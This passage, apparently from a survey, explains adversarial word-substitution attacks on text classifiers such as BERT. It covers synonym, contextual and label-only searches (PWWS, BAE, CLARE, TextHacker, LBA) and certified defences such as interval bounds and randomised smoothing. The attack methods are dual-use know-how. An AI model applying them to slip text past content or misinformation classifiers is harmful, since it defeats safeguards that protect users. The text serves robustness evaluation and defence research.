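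When Jin and colleagues replaced random words instead of using the ranking, BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues found that ranking added little to the success rate with word vectors. The two results may be compatible, because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, so their random attacker could not make up for a poor choice by changing more words. The ranking probably does more to reduce the number of changes than to make success possible.

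### PWWS

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack built on WordNet. PWWS first finds the best replacement for every word, then chooses the order in which to replace them based partly on each replacement's effect. TextFooler instead ranks the words before looking for replacements.

Let $S_i$ be the fall in confidence when an "unknown" placeholder replaces word $i$, and $\Delta P_i$ the fall when the best synonym replaces it. The attacker ranks words by

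$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i.$$

In the earlier example, "a warm and funny film", hiding "funny", "warm" and "film" lowered the confidence by 0.33, 0.14 and 0.03. If the best synonyms lower it by 0.36, 0.40 and 0.05, the scores are 0.140, 0.129 and 0.014. The attack therefore replaces "funny" first, even though "warm" has the more damaging synonym. The weighting is mild, however, as "funny" gets only 1.2 times the weight of "warm" even though hiding it lowered the confidence more than twice as much.

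With three synonyms per word, this ranking takes 13 queries before the attacker combines any replacements: one for the original, three for the placeholders and nine for the synonyms. The greedy attacker in the earlier example finished the whole attack in ten queries.

In 2019, PWWS cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 84.86% to 2.00% by replacing 3.38% of the words. It had less effect on classifiers with more labels. The accuracy of an LSTM that sorted questions into ten topics fell from 92.00% to 53.00%, even though PWWS replaced 35.10% of the words.

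PWWS has no similarity constraint on words or sentences. Hauser and colleagues found that adding a word-vector threshold removes most of its successful attacks, so many of WordNet's synonyms are not close neighbours in the counter-fitted table.

Besides using synonyms, the original attack can replace a named entity, such as a place or a person, with another of the same type that is common in texts with other labels. Ren and colleagues say this changes the meaning only slightly, but a news report with a different place name hardly means the same thing. In one of their examples, replacing the rating "1/10" with "7" is enough to change the classifier's label for a review from negative to positive. The "7" probably came from the named-entity rule, since it isn't a synonym of "1/10".

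The PWWS code in TextAttack imports only WordNet replacements, with rules against changing stopwords or changing the same word twice, so running it probably tests a narrower attack than the published one.

### Genetic and particle-swarm attacks

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, improve a population of 60 altered texts over at most 20 rounds instead of using the greedy search.

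To create an altered text, the attacker picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours. The attacker takes up to eight neighbours from the counter-fitted table, keeps the four that a language model scores as most natural in that place, and inserts the one that most raises the score of the desired wrong label. In each round, the attacker draws pairs of texts, favouring those with higher scores, and builds a new text from each pair by choosing each word at random from one of the two. The attacker then makes one more replacement in each new text. The best text of the round carries over unchanged to the next.

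Mixing texts can find combinations of replacements that a greedy search misses, but it takes many queries. At four queries for each new text, 20 rounds could take almost 5,000 queries.

On IMDB reviews cut to 100 words, the genetic attack succeeded against an LSTM 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version, which used the same replacement step without a population, succeeded 52% of the time. On natural language inference, where the sentences had about nine words, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time.

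Jin and colleagues compare these figures with TextFooler's 99.7% and 95.8%, but the two attacks were tested under different conditions. TextFooler could choose from 50 neighbours, compared with eight for Alzantot and colleagues' attack. In the inference test, their attack also had to change "entailment" to "contradiction" or the reverse, while any wrong label counted as a success for TextFooler.

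Particle swarm optimisation also works with a population of altered texts. In every round, it updates each text by copying some words from the best version that text has reached so far and some from the best version found across the population, and it occasionally makes random changes. Researchers first combined this search with HowNet's replacements, but it works with any list.

### Synonyms of the wrong sense

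A listed synonym may match a different sense of a word from the one used in the sentence. In one review in the paper by Ren and colleagues, the reviewer complains that a well-shot film makes no sense. A simpler attack that they ran for comparison, which also used WordNet, replaced "sense" with "gumption" and "well shot" with "easily hit". Both replacements have a basis in WordNet, but neither fits the review.

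PWWS needs fewer replacements and makes the same kind of mistake. It changed "a great show" to "a big show", which turned the label from positive to negative. "Big" is a synonym of "great" when "great" refers to size. Here "great" meant "very good", so the replacement removed an opinion that the classifier was right to use.

Word vectors have this problem too, because the table has one vector for all of a word's senses. In an example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". The two words are close in meaning when evidence shows something, but not when a person shows money to someone. The part-of-speech check did not catch the error because both words are verbs, and the sentence check missed it too.

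Even a replacement that fits the sentence can change the correct label. In natural language inference, the premise "A kid is running" entails the hypothesis "A kid is running", but replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis removes the entailment. A sentiment classifier could ignore this difference.

An attacker could choose fewer synonyms with the wrong meaning by first identifying the sense in which a word is used, or by using a language model to find words that fit the context, as contextual attacks do. Human raters have given many listed synonyms low ratings, and they rated those from WordNet even lower when they saw the surrounding text.

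### Checking every combination at once

A fixed list helps the defender, who knows every possible replacement in advance and may be able to prove that no combination of them changes the label of a given input. Such a proof is called a certificate, and certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

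The set of allowed replacements must not change during the attack. In the genetic attack it does change, because the attacker looks up neighbours of the current text, so one replacement can allow or rule out others. Jia and colleagues prevented this by computing all allowed replacements from the original text and permitting only one replacement per position. Even with these limits, the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ possible versions, and the maximum for any review is $10^{271}$.

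Their method, interval bound propagation, avoids listing the versions. A small invented classifier shows how it works. Each word has a vector with two coordinates. The classifier adds up the vectors and subtracts the second total from the first, and a result above zero means "positive". The input is "funny film", with these options:

| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate | First minus second |
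|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| humorous | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| comical | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| movie | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For each position, the defender notes the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. The first word gives the intervals [1.0, 2.0] and [0.2, 0.9], and the second gives [0.4, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.2]. Adding them gives [1.4, 2.5] for the first total and [0.3, 1.1] for the second. The lowest possible result is 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3. This is above zero, so all six versions are positive, and the defender does not have to test any of them.

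The true minimum is 1.0, for "humorous film" or "humorous movie". The bound is lower because it combines the first coordinate of "comical" with the second coordinate of "humorous", and no word on the list has both. If the classifier required a result above 0.5, it would still label all six versions positive, but the defender could no longer prove this from the bound.

The defender passes the intervals through the neural network layer by layer. Jia and colleagues derived the rules for operations common in language models, such as multiplying two uncertain values. The smallest and largest possible products are among the four products of the intervals' endpoints.

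Training a model in the ordinary way leaves the intervals too wide to be of use. Jia and colleagues therefore train the model to keep them narrow, by minimising

$$(1-\kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u,$$

where $f$ is the ordinary loss, $u$ is the upper bound on the loss over all versions, and $\kappa$ sets how much the bound counts. They also let the model learn to rearrange the word vectors so that synonyms fit into tight boxes. Without that step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on their development data.

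For a convolutional network, an older type of model that reads short runs of words, they report these results on IMDB in 2019:

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The third model's robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. The bounds for the first two models are too far apart to estimate their robust accuracy closely. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

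Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. On these figures, the robust model gives more correct answers overall once about 11% of inputs come from such an attacker. Training also took two to four times as long.

A certificate covers only the replacements on the list used to compute it. Jia and colleagues allowed eight neighbours per word and used a language model to remove replacements that sounded unnatural, so TextFooler, which uses 50 neighbours per word, can produce texts outside the certificate. Defenders can use the same method against typos if they fix the allowed edits in advance. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies it to both character substitutions and synonyms.

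Depth is a more serious limit because the intervals widen from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT they became too loose to use. Subword tokens are another obstacle, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022). This is probably because a word and its synonym may split into different numbers of tokens, so their vectors no longer line up position by position.

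### Certificates from many random versions

Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the classifier's outputs. The defender classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a small change to the input cannot alter the result.

SAFER, an early method of this kind, picks replacements uniformly from a word's synonyms. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, make closer synonyms more likely. They measure an attack by adding up ranks: replacing a word with its closest synonym costs 1, with its fourth closest 4, and so on. The label is safe from any attack with a total cost of at most

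$$R = \max\left\{\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln(1-p_A+p_B)\right\},$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $\epsilon$ is 5 divided by the size of the synonym set. With 50 synonyms per word, $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the vote is 90% to 10%, the two expressions give about 11.0 and 16.1, so the certificate covers a total cost of 16. The attacker could replace four words with their fourth-closest synonyms, or 16 words with their closest, and the label would stay the same. With 250 synonyms and the same vote, the limit would rise to 80, but the copies would be more heavily altered and the vote would probably be closer.

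Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 12-layer version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters. An ordinary BERT classified 91.52% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly. The certified accuracies were:

| Synonyms per word | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 82.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| 250 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

CISS, introduced in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, combines smoothing with interval bounds. In Zhang and colleagues' results, CISS is 5.2 points more accurate than Text-CRS with 250 synonyms, although they write that Text-CRS is more accurate than both competing methods in all settings.

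The older figure, 74.2% from Jia and colleagues, covers every combination of replacements from the list. Zhang and colleagues report 89.6% without a minimum attack cost, so a certificate that covers one mild replacement may count as much in the table as one that covers fifty. They report separately that certified accuracy declines as that cost rises and eventually drops to zero. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that certification has improved by 15 points.

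Smoothing places no formal limit on the size of the model, but it takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues classified 100,000 altered copies of each review to estimate the vote with 99.9% confidence. They also trained the classifier on altered text first, which a company that rents its model may be unable to do.

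## Contextual attacks, which ask a language model for replacements

A contextual attack takes its replacements from a masked language model such as BERT, whose suggestions depend on the rest of the sentence. WordNet, by contrast, lists the same synonyms for "great" whether a reviewer is praising a show or describing its size.

Given a sentence with a gap, the model computes a score $s_z$ for every token $z$ in its vocabulary (about 30,000 tokens for BERT) and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

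$$p(z \mid \text{sentence}) = \frac{e^{s_z}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}.$$

Suppose a review contains "The film was wonderful" and the attacker hides the last word. For "The film was [hidden]", the proposals might include these three, with invented probabilities:

| Proposal | Probability | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.12 | keeps the opinion |
| terrible | 0.05 | reverses the opinion |
| long | 0.04 | replaces the opinion with a remark about length |

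All three words fit the sentence, but only "great" preserves the sentence's meaning. With "wonderful" hidden, nothing in the sentence shows what the reviewer thought, and people write all three versions about films. More context, such as "I laughed from start to finish" just before it, would probably make "great" more likely and "terrible" less likely.

Newer attacks still tend to change the meaning of the text. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, took replacements from RoBERTa, and human judges found that only 7% of the altered texts they checked kept their meaning. Fazla and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the masked language model can propose words that fit the context but are antonyms of the original word.

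### BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE

The best-known contextual attacks all date from 2020. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to generate replacements for a word while leaving that word visible. In the paper's example, "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well if the attacker hid "cat", but leaving "cat" visible steers BERT towards related words. This also saves time, because a single run on the original sentence gives candidates for every position.

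The rest of the attack is the earlier greedy search with one extra step. Before trying a word's candidates on the victim model, the attacker removes stopwords and, for sentiment classifiers, any antonyms found in a dictionary.

Words that BERT splits into several tokens take more work to replace, because each token has its own candidates. With 48 candidates per token, a two-token word has 2,304 possible replacements and a three-token word has 110,592. The attacker uses BERT to score how natural these combinations are and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

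*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word to be replaced and takes BERT's 50 most likely proposals. It discards proposals that are a different part of speech or change the sentence vector too much. The attack has four modes: replace a word, insert a word next to an existing one, do either, or replace a word and then insert another beside it. In one example, the replace mode turned "Our server was great and we had perfect service" into "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service".

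*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which adds a third operation, the merge, to replacement and insertion. A merge replaces two neighbouring words with a single gap for the language model to fill, so "New York" might become "Seattle". For every position, the attacker finds the most damaging replacement, insertion and merge, and keeps the best of the three. The attacker then applies these changes in order, starting with the one that lowers the victim model's confidence most. This ranking takes the new word into account, while BERT-Attack and BAE rank positions before they have any candidates.

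CLARE has no fixed number of candidates. A token qualifies if its probability exceeds one threshold and the resulting sentence's similarity to the original exceeds another. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives these thresholds as 0.005 and 0.7. Since the probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 tokens can pass the first threshold. In a predictable place such as "New [hidden] City", perhaps only one or two will, while BAE would still consider 50.

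| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | replace | replace, insert | replace, insert, merge |
| Language model | BERT | BERT | distilled RoBERTa |
| Text the model reads | original, word visible | current version, with a gap | original, with a gap |
| Candidates | 48 most likely | 50 most likely | probability above 0.005 |
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.2 | 0.936 | 0.7 |
| Other limits | at most 40% of words | same part of speech | one change per position |

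The figures for BERT-Attack and the 0.936 for BAE are the settings Hauser and colleagues report for TextAttack's versions of these attacks. Some differ from the original settings.

### How the settings change the attack

BERT-Attack and BAE are so similar that the BAE code in OpenAttack, another open-source library, is adapted from BERT-Attack. But when Hauser and colleagues ran both on the same BERT news classifier, BERT-Attack succeeded on 79% of inputs and BAE on 14%. The main reason is probably the similarity threshold. BERT-Attack's minimum cosine similarity of 0.2 allows the vectors for the original and altered sentences to be up to 78 degrees apart, while BAE's minimum of 0.936 allows only 21 degrees.

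BAE's similarity threshold is uncertain. Garg and Ramakrishnan's paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8. But according to comments in TextAttack's source code that quote emails from one of them, they built BAE on TextFooler's code, which left out a division by π when computing similarity. In that code, a threshold of 0.8 apparently meant $1 - \theta \ge 0.8$, so the angle $\theta$ between the vectors could be at most 0.2 radians.

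TextAttack's developers corrected for the missing π and got $1 - 0.2/\pi = 0.936$. That is the right value for angular similarity, but their code applies it to cosine similarity, where the equivalent limit would be 0.980. The same threshold therefore has three possible meanings:

| Version of BAE's threshold | Largest angle allowed |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of 0.8, as in the paper | 37° |
| Cosine similarity of 0.936, as in TextAttack | 21° |
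| Angle of 0.2 radians, as the original code apparently worked | 11° |

Like TextFooler, the original code compared each new version of the text with the previous one, whereas TextAttack compares it with the original text. Both implementations compare only a window of 15 words around the change. For texts shorter than the window, the original code lowered the threshold to 0.1, which accepts almost everything, and TextAttack skips the check.

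Garg and Ramakrishnan explain the need for the check by warning that BERT may replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". But that sentence has only four words, which is too short for the strict check, and the part-of-speech filter would not block the swap because both words are adjectives. BAE is therefore much more permissive on short messages than a reader would expect from the 0.936 threshold.

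The number of candidates varies as well. TextAttack originally gave BERT-Attack 48 candidates, a figure its developers got from correspondence with one of the attack's designers. The TextAttack documentation now lists a default of 8, to keep the running time manageable. OpenAttack uses 36. For a nine-word sentence, if the cap of 40% allows three changed words and every word is replaceable, the number of altered versions before the similarity check is

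$$9K + 36K^2 + 84K^3,$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates per word. That gives 9,373,104 versions with 48 candidates and 45,384 with 8, so a classifier could look more robust after a software update that changed nothing but a default.

The default versions of BAE in both libraries never insert words, so an evaluator who runs them will miss attacks that depend on insertion. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's 2020 tests on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, 24.3% of the test sentences were misclassified when the attacker could replace or insert words but not when the attacker could only replace them.

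CLARE depends even more on its thresholds. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that replacing, inserting and merging can together turn any text into any other. Without the limits on probability, similarity and number of changes, the perturbation set would contain every text.

### Candidates that depend on the sentence

In a synonym attack, each word's list of allowed forms depends only on the word, and the perturbation set is the product of these lists. In BERT-Attack and CLARE, the list for each position depends on the whole original sentence, so "great" may have different candidates in two reviews, or in two places in the same review.

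The lists in these two attacks stay the same during the attack, however, because the attacker runs the language model only on the original text. Before the similarity check and the cap on changed words, BERT-Attack's perturbation set is still a product of lists, although the attacker needs new lists for every input.

BAE is different because BERT reads the version that the attacker has already altered, so each replacement can change the options for the next word. Take the sentence "He played the guitar", and suppose BERT gives two proposals for each gap. For the verb it proposes "tuned" and "bought". The options for the noun then depend on which verb the attacker has chosen:

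| Verb | Options for the noun |
|---|---|
| played | guitar, piano, villain |
| tuned | guitar, piano, engine |
| bought | guitar, house, tickets |

BAE can reach nine sentences here, including the original. These use six different words in the noun position and three in the other, so the smallest product of fixed word lists that covers them contains 3 × 6 = 18 sentences, half of which BAE cannot reach.

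The order of replacements also matters. If the attacker first replaces "guitar" with "villain", BERT might then propose "defeated" for the verb. The attacker can't reach "He defeated the villain" by starting with the verb, because "defeated" doesn't fit "He [hidden] the guitar". BAE chooses the order using the victim model's scores, so identical settings can produce different altered versions of the same sentence for two classifiers.

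Neither way of choosing candidates is clearly better. If the lists are based on the original sentence, the replacements can clash. "Tuned" and "villain" each fit "He played the guitar", but together they give "He tuned the villain". Updating the lists as the text changes avoids such clashes but allows the meaning to drift, for example to "He tuned the engine", which makes sense but has nothing to do with music.

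Changing lists also make it much harder to enumerate the perturbation set. The earlier nine-word sentence with five replacements per word had 10,077,695 altered versions. If an attacker takes the words in one fixed order and gets five new proposals each time, the number is the same. But every partly altered text now needs its own run of the language model to find the next candidates, so listing all the versions takes

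$$1 + 6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^8 = 2{,}015{,}539$$

runs. BERT-Attack needs one run, if none of the words splits into several tokens. Allowing other orders would add more versions and more runs.

### Certifying and repeating the test

Interval bounds require a fixed set of options at each position. For BERT-Attack, a defender could get these sets by running BERT on the input and saving the candidates it lists for each position, although robust training would require doing this for every training text. The certificate would apply only to that version of BERT and that number of candidates. For BAE, the defender would have to include every word that any sequence of replacements could put at a position, which might be a large part of the vocabulary.

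A certificate that covers so many words may not even be desirable. If the allowed versions of "The film was wonderful" include "The film was terrible", the certificate would prove that the classifier labels both sentences positive, and so gets the second one wrong.

Repeating a contextual attack requires the same language model and settings. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried CLARE with RoBERTa and with BERT and report better results with RoBERTa. In TextAttack, the user can choose the language model, the number of candidates, the minimum probability and the maximum number of surrounding words given to the model. If that maximum is small, the earlier sentence "I laughed from start to finish" might no longer influence the proposed replacements.

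Naming the model may not be enough to make a contextual attack repeatable. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, trained BERT further on unlabelled text from each dataset before using it to attack. A BERT trained further on film reviews will probably propose different words from the standard version, which gives the attacker a different perturbation set. A team that wants others to repeat its test should therefore publish the altered texts along with the exact model and settings.

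### Attacks that combine a list with a language model

Many attacks use both a synonym list and a language model. An evaluator can classify them by checking whether all the permitted replacements for a word can be listed before seeing the sentence. If they can, a defender can prepare for that list, and the attack is better called a synonym attack, even if a language model later removes some of the options.

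Li, Zhang and colleagues built one such hybrid for comparison. It takes TextFooler's candidates from the table of word vectors and uses the language model GPT-2 to remove those that don't fit the sentence. Every replacement still comes from TextFooler's list, so this is a synonym attack with an extra constraint. The same is true of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which also uses a language model to choose among listed neighbours.

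Hauser and colleagues filtered BERT-Attack's proposals, keeping only words with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original in the counter-fitted table. Every word that passes this filter could be listed in advance, so the filtered attack is better called a synonym attack. The filter reduced BERT-Attack's success rate on the news classifier from 79% to 21%, and BAE's from 14% to 0.3%. Most of the original successes apparently depended on words that the filter removed.

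BERT-Attack's antonym filter removes "terrible" as a replacement for "wonderful" but leaves "long" and thousands of other words that are neither synonyms nor antonyms, so the filter doesn't make BERT-Attack a synonym attack.

Xu and colleagues use word similarity as a weight instead of a filter. Their attacker hides several neighbouring words at once, usually three, and draws replacements with probability proportional to

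$$p_{\text{lm}}(z) \times e^{5(c_z - 1)},$$

where $p_{\text{lm}}(z)$ is BERT's probability for the word $z$ and $c_z$ is the cosine similarity between its counter-fitted vector and the combined vector of the hidden words. In the earlier example with only "wonderful" hidden, suppose this similarity is 0.8 for "great" and 0.1 for "terrible". BERT alone made "great" 2.4 times as likely as "terrible", and the weight raises that to about 80 times. But "terrible" is still possible, as is every other word in the vocabulary, so this remains a contextual attack.

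*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is harder to classify because it lets the attacker use typos, WordNet synonyms, words with similar BERT vectors, or any combination of these. To find words with similar vectors, the attacker first computes BERT vectors for each common word from up to 100 Wikipedia sentences, one vector per sentence. The attacker then computes the vector of the word in the input and keeps only the words that appear often enough among its nearest neighbours.

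In SemAttack, the neighbours of "experienced" include "skilled" and "trained" in the sentence "They need to hire experienced sales rep", and "saw" and "encountered" in "what I've experienced here". The stored vectors are a fixed resource, as in a synonym attack, and the attacker never uses BERT to fill a gap. But listing the replacements for "experienced" requires knowing how the sentence uses it, so this part of SemAttack behaves like a contextual attack for counting and certification.

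SemAttack is a typo, synonym and contextual attack at once when all three of its sources are switched on. Wang, Xu and colleagues note that Robust Encodings, which defends only against typos, is difficult to apply here. A combined attack can show whether a classifier fails at all, but its success rate doesn't show which defence the classifier needs. To find that out, an evaluator can run each source separately.

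An attacker can also prompt a large language model for words to replace "wonderful" in a particular sentence without changing the sentence's meaning. Unlike a masked language model filling a gap, the large model receives both the original word and an instruction to keep the meaning. It may still suggest words that change the meaning, so its answers need the same checks as other replacements. The perturbation set also depends on the wording of the prompt, and on chance if the model samples its answers. If a company runs the model and later updates it, it may be impossible to generate the same set again.

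Asking a language model for word replacements is a contextual attack only if the prompt includes the sentence, so that the candidates depend on context. If the attacker asks once for synonyms of each word in a vocabulary and reuses the answers for every input, the result is a fixed list like WordNet, and the attack is a synonym attack. Asking the model to rewrite the whole sentence produces a paraphrase, which may change the word order and grammar, and none of the word-by-word perturbation sets covers that.

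## What the attacker has to know

An attacker uses two kinds of knowledge, which papers often conflate. The first is knowledge of language: spelling rules or a keyboard layout for typos, a thesaurus or word vectors for synonyms, and a pretrained language model for contextual replacements. The attacker can get all of these without querying the victim model. The second is knowledge of the victim model, which depends on the attacker's level of access: none, labels only, confidence scores, or gradients. Gradients show how the model's output responds to small changes in its input vectors, and computing them requires the model's parameters.

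An attacker can combine any kind of language knowledge with any level of access to the classifier. In the table, HLBB (2021), TextHoaxer (2022), TextHacker (2022) and LBA (2026) use only the classifier's output labels, HotFlip (2018) and A2T (2021) use its gradients, and GAversary (2026), a genetic attack, uses its scores.

| Access to the victim model | Typo | Synonym | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
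| None | MulTypo, fixed-rule typos | fixed-rule synonyms | fixed-rule contextual changes |
| Labels | one-edit attack of Pruthi and colleagues | HLBB, TextHoaxer, TextHacker, LBA | – |
| Scores | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, PWWS, genetic attack, particle swarm, GAversary | BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE |
| Gradients | HotFlip | A2T | – |

The fixed-rule attacks come from Chen and colleagues, who also point out that most existing attacks assume access only to confidence scores. Pruthi and colleagues' one-edit attack needs only labels because the attacker tries every permitted typo. TextBugger would appear in four cells because it mixes typos with synonyms and has one version that uses scores and another that uses gradients. Combinations marked with a dash are still possible. For example, a label-only search could take its candidates from BERT as easily as from a synonym list.

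The usual terms "black-box" and "white-box" do not identify the level of access, so a reader has to check what the attacker receives. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "black-box" for any attack that sees only the model's output, whether scores or labels. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) calls one of its attacks "gray-box" because the attack removes each word in turn and measures the effect on the score, but it lists TextFooler, which does the same, as black-box. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has the scores, the training data and a general description of the model.

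### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns very little by starting from the original text. In the earlier example, replacing "funny" with "comical" lowered the confidence in "positive" from 0.94 to 0.58, but the label stayed the same, so this attacker would not know that the change had helped.

In a label-only attack, the attacker therefore usually replaces words at random until the label flips, then tries to undo as many changes as possible. Suppose the first attempt is "a cordial and comical movie", and the classifier labels it negative. Putting "film" back leaves the label negative, so the attacker keeps "film". Putting "warm" back makes the label positive again, so "cordial" has to stay. Suppose "comical" has to stay for the same reason. The attacker ends up with "a cordial and comical film", the same sentence that the greedy search found, after five queries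 instead of ten. But the first attempt was lucky. In a long review, the first misclassified version may have dozens of changed words, and undoing them takes many more queries.

TextHacker, by Yu and colleagues, gets more information from these queries by keeping a weight for every candidate word at every position. If the text is still misclassified after a swap, the attacker adds a reward $r$ to the new word's weight and subtracts $2r$ from the old word's. The total for that position falls by $r$, which marks the position as less important. If the swap restores the correct label, the attacker reverses the signs. The attacker then prefers to undo changes at positions with low totals.

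In 2022, Yu and colleagues compared label-only and score-based synonym attacks on BERT, with 2,000 queries per text. These are the success rates in percent:

| Attack | Access | AG's News | IMDB | Film-review sentences | Yelp | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | scores | 40.5 | 50.9 | 65.6 | 36.6 | 64.2 |
| Particle swarm | scores | 45.8 | 60.3 | 74.4 | 47.9 | 64.7 |
| HLBB | labels | 54.7 | 77.0 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 |
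| TextHoaxer | labels | 52.0 | 78.8 | 67.1 | 58.3 | 83.1 |
| TextHacker | labels | 63.2 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 87.2 |

On four of the five datasets, every label-only attack beat both score-based ones. Scores may still be useful to an attacker. Particle swarm averaged over 20,000 queries in the tests by Yoo and colleagues, so a limit of 2,000 probably stops it early, and a greedy attack such as TextFooler would have been a fairer comparison. But the results suggest that a company gains little protection by hiding its classifier's scores.

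LBA, published in July 2026, aims to need fewer queries. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, also start from a random misclassified text. They repeatedly pick one of the changed positions and propose another synonym for it, but they decide whether the proposal is worth a query before sending it to the victim model. The decision depends on

$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x', x), \qquad A(x') = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}},$$

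where $x'$ is the proposed text, $x$ is the original, $j$ is the position of the new word, and $f(j)$ counts how often that position has been among the changes that flipped the label. $Q$ combines sentence similarity, the reduction in changed words, grammar and fluency, all of which the attacker can measure without the victim model. A proposal with a higher $\pi$ than the current text is more likely to go through, but the attacker sometimes accepts a worse one. This lets the search return to positions that a greedy attacker would have settled for good.

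The formula for $A$ is very sensitive to small counts. Counts of 3, 1 and 0 at three positions give values of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so a few early flips can dominate the search. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with their weights and used a function that levels off at high values. Guo and colleagues nevertheless report that LBA beats earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT and GPT-4o.

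### What scores and gradients add

Confidence scores show the attacker partial progress long before the label changes. The greedy search depends on these scores to rank words and compare candidates.

With gradients, the attacker can estimate the effect of many replacements at once. If $v_i$ is the vector of the current word, $v'$ the vector of a replacement, and $L$ the model's loss (a measure of its error), then

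$$L(x') - L(x) \approx (v' - v_i) \cdot \nabla_{v_i} L.$$

One forward and backward pass gives the gradient for every position, whereas ranking words by deletion takes one query per word. But the gradient reliably estimates the effect of a change only when the change is small, and replacing a word can move its vector a long way. Przybyła and colleagues also note that following a gradient can lead to points that don't correspond to any real text. A2T avoids this by using gradients only to rank the words and taking the replacements from a table of word vectors.

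Chen and colleagues tried gradients for the same purpose, averaging them along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. In pilot experiments they found no advantage over confidence scores, so they left gradients out of their main tests. They add that other ways of using gradients might work better.

### Why guided typos have a better worst-case score

The earlier typo scores for RoBERTa-base, which had 95.3% accuracy on clean film-review sentences, came from typos placed by fixed rules. Chen and colleagues also tested typos guided by confidence scores:

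| Characters changed | Fixed rules: average | Fixed rules: worst case | Guided: average | Guided: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 30% | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 |
| 60% | 54.4 | 0.1 | 48.0 | 5.8 |

Guided typos do more damage on average than fixed rules, as one would expect. But the worst-case score is much higher with guided typos, which makes the better-informed attacker look weaker. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because the guided attack edits only certain important words and so searches a smaller set of possible edits.

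An attacker who chooses which words to misspell has far fewer versions to try. The sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy" has about 2.4 million versions with one edit in each of two words, but only 110,087 if those words are "sweet" and "playful". Versions that misspell the same few chosen words are also likely to succeed or fail together.

The scores fit this explanation. At the 5% level, the guided attack found at least one misclassified version for 33.7% of the sentences, and the model classified only about 16% of the versions of those sentences correctly. Fixed rules found a misclassified version for 64.5% of the sentences, but the model still classified about 85% of the versions of those sentences correctly. Guided typos therefore fooled the model on fewer sentences, but they did so with most versions of those sentences.

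Having scores can't make an attacker weaker, because an attacker who has them can still try random typos. The worst-case score against an attacker with scores is therefore at most 35.5 at the 5% level, even though the guided attack alone gives 66.3. An evaluator can get a better estimate by pooling the versions of each sentence from both attacks and counting the sentence as robust only if the model classifies all of them correctly.

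The worst-case score for fixed rules also implicitly assumes that the attacker can at least see the model's labels, since an attacker with no access can't tell which of 100 misspelled versions worked. The average score is more relevant to an attacker who sends a single message without any access. At the 5% level, the model would misclassify about one such message in ten.

### Counting queries

The attacker's access also includes a query budget. Guo and colleagues say this budget is limited in practice because queries cost money and sending many similar inputs may expose the attacker.

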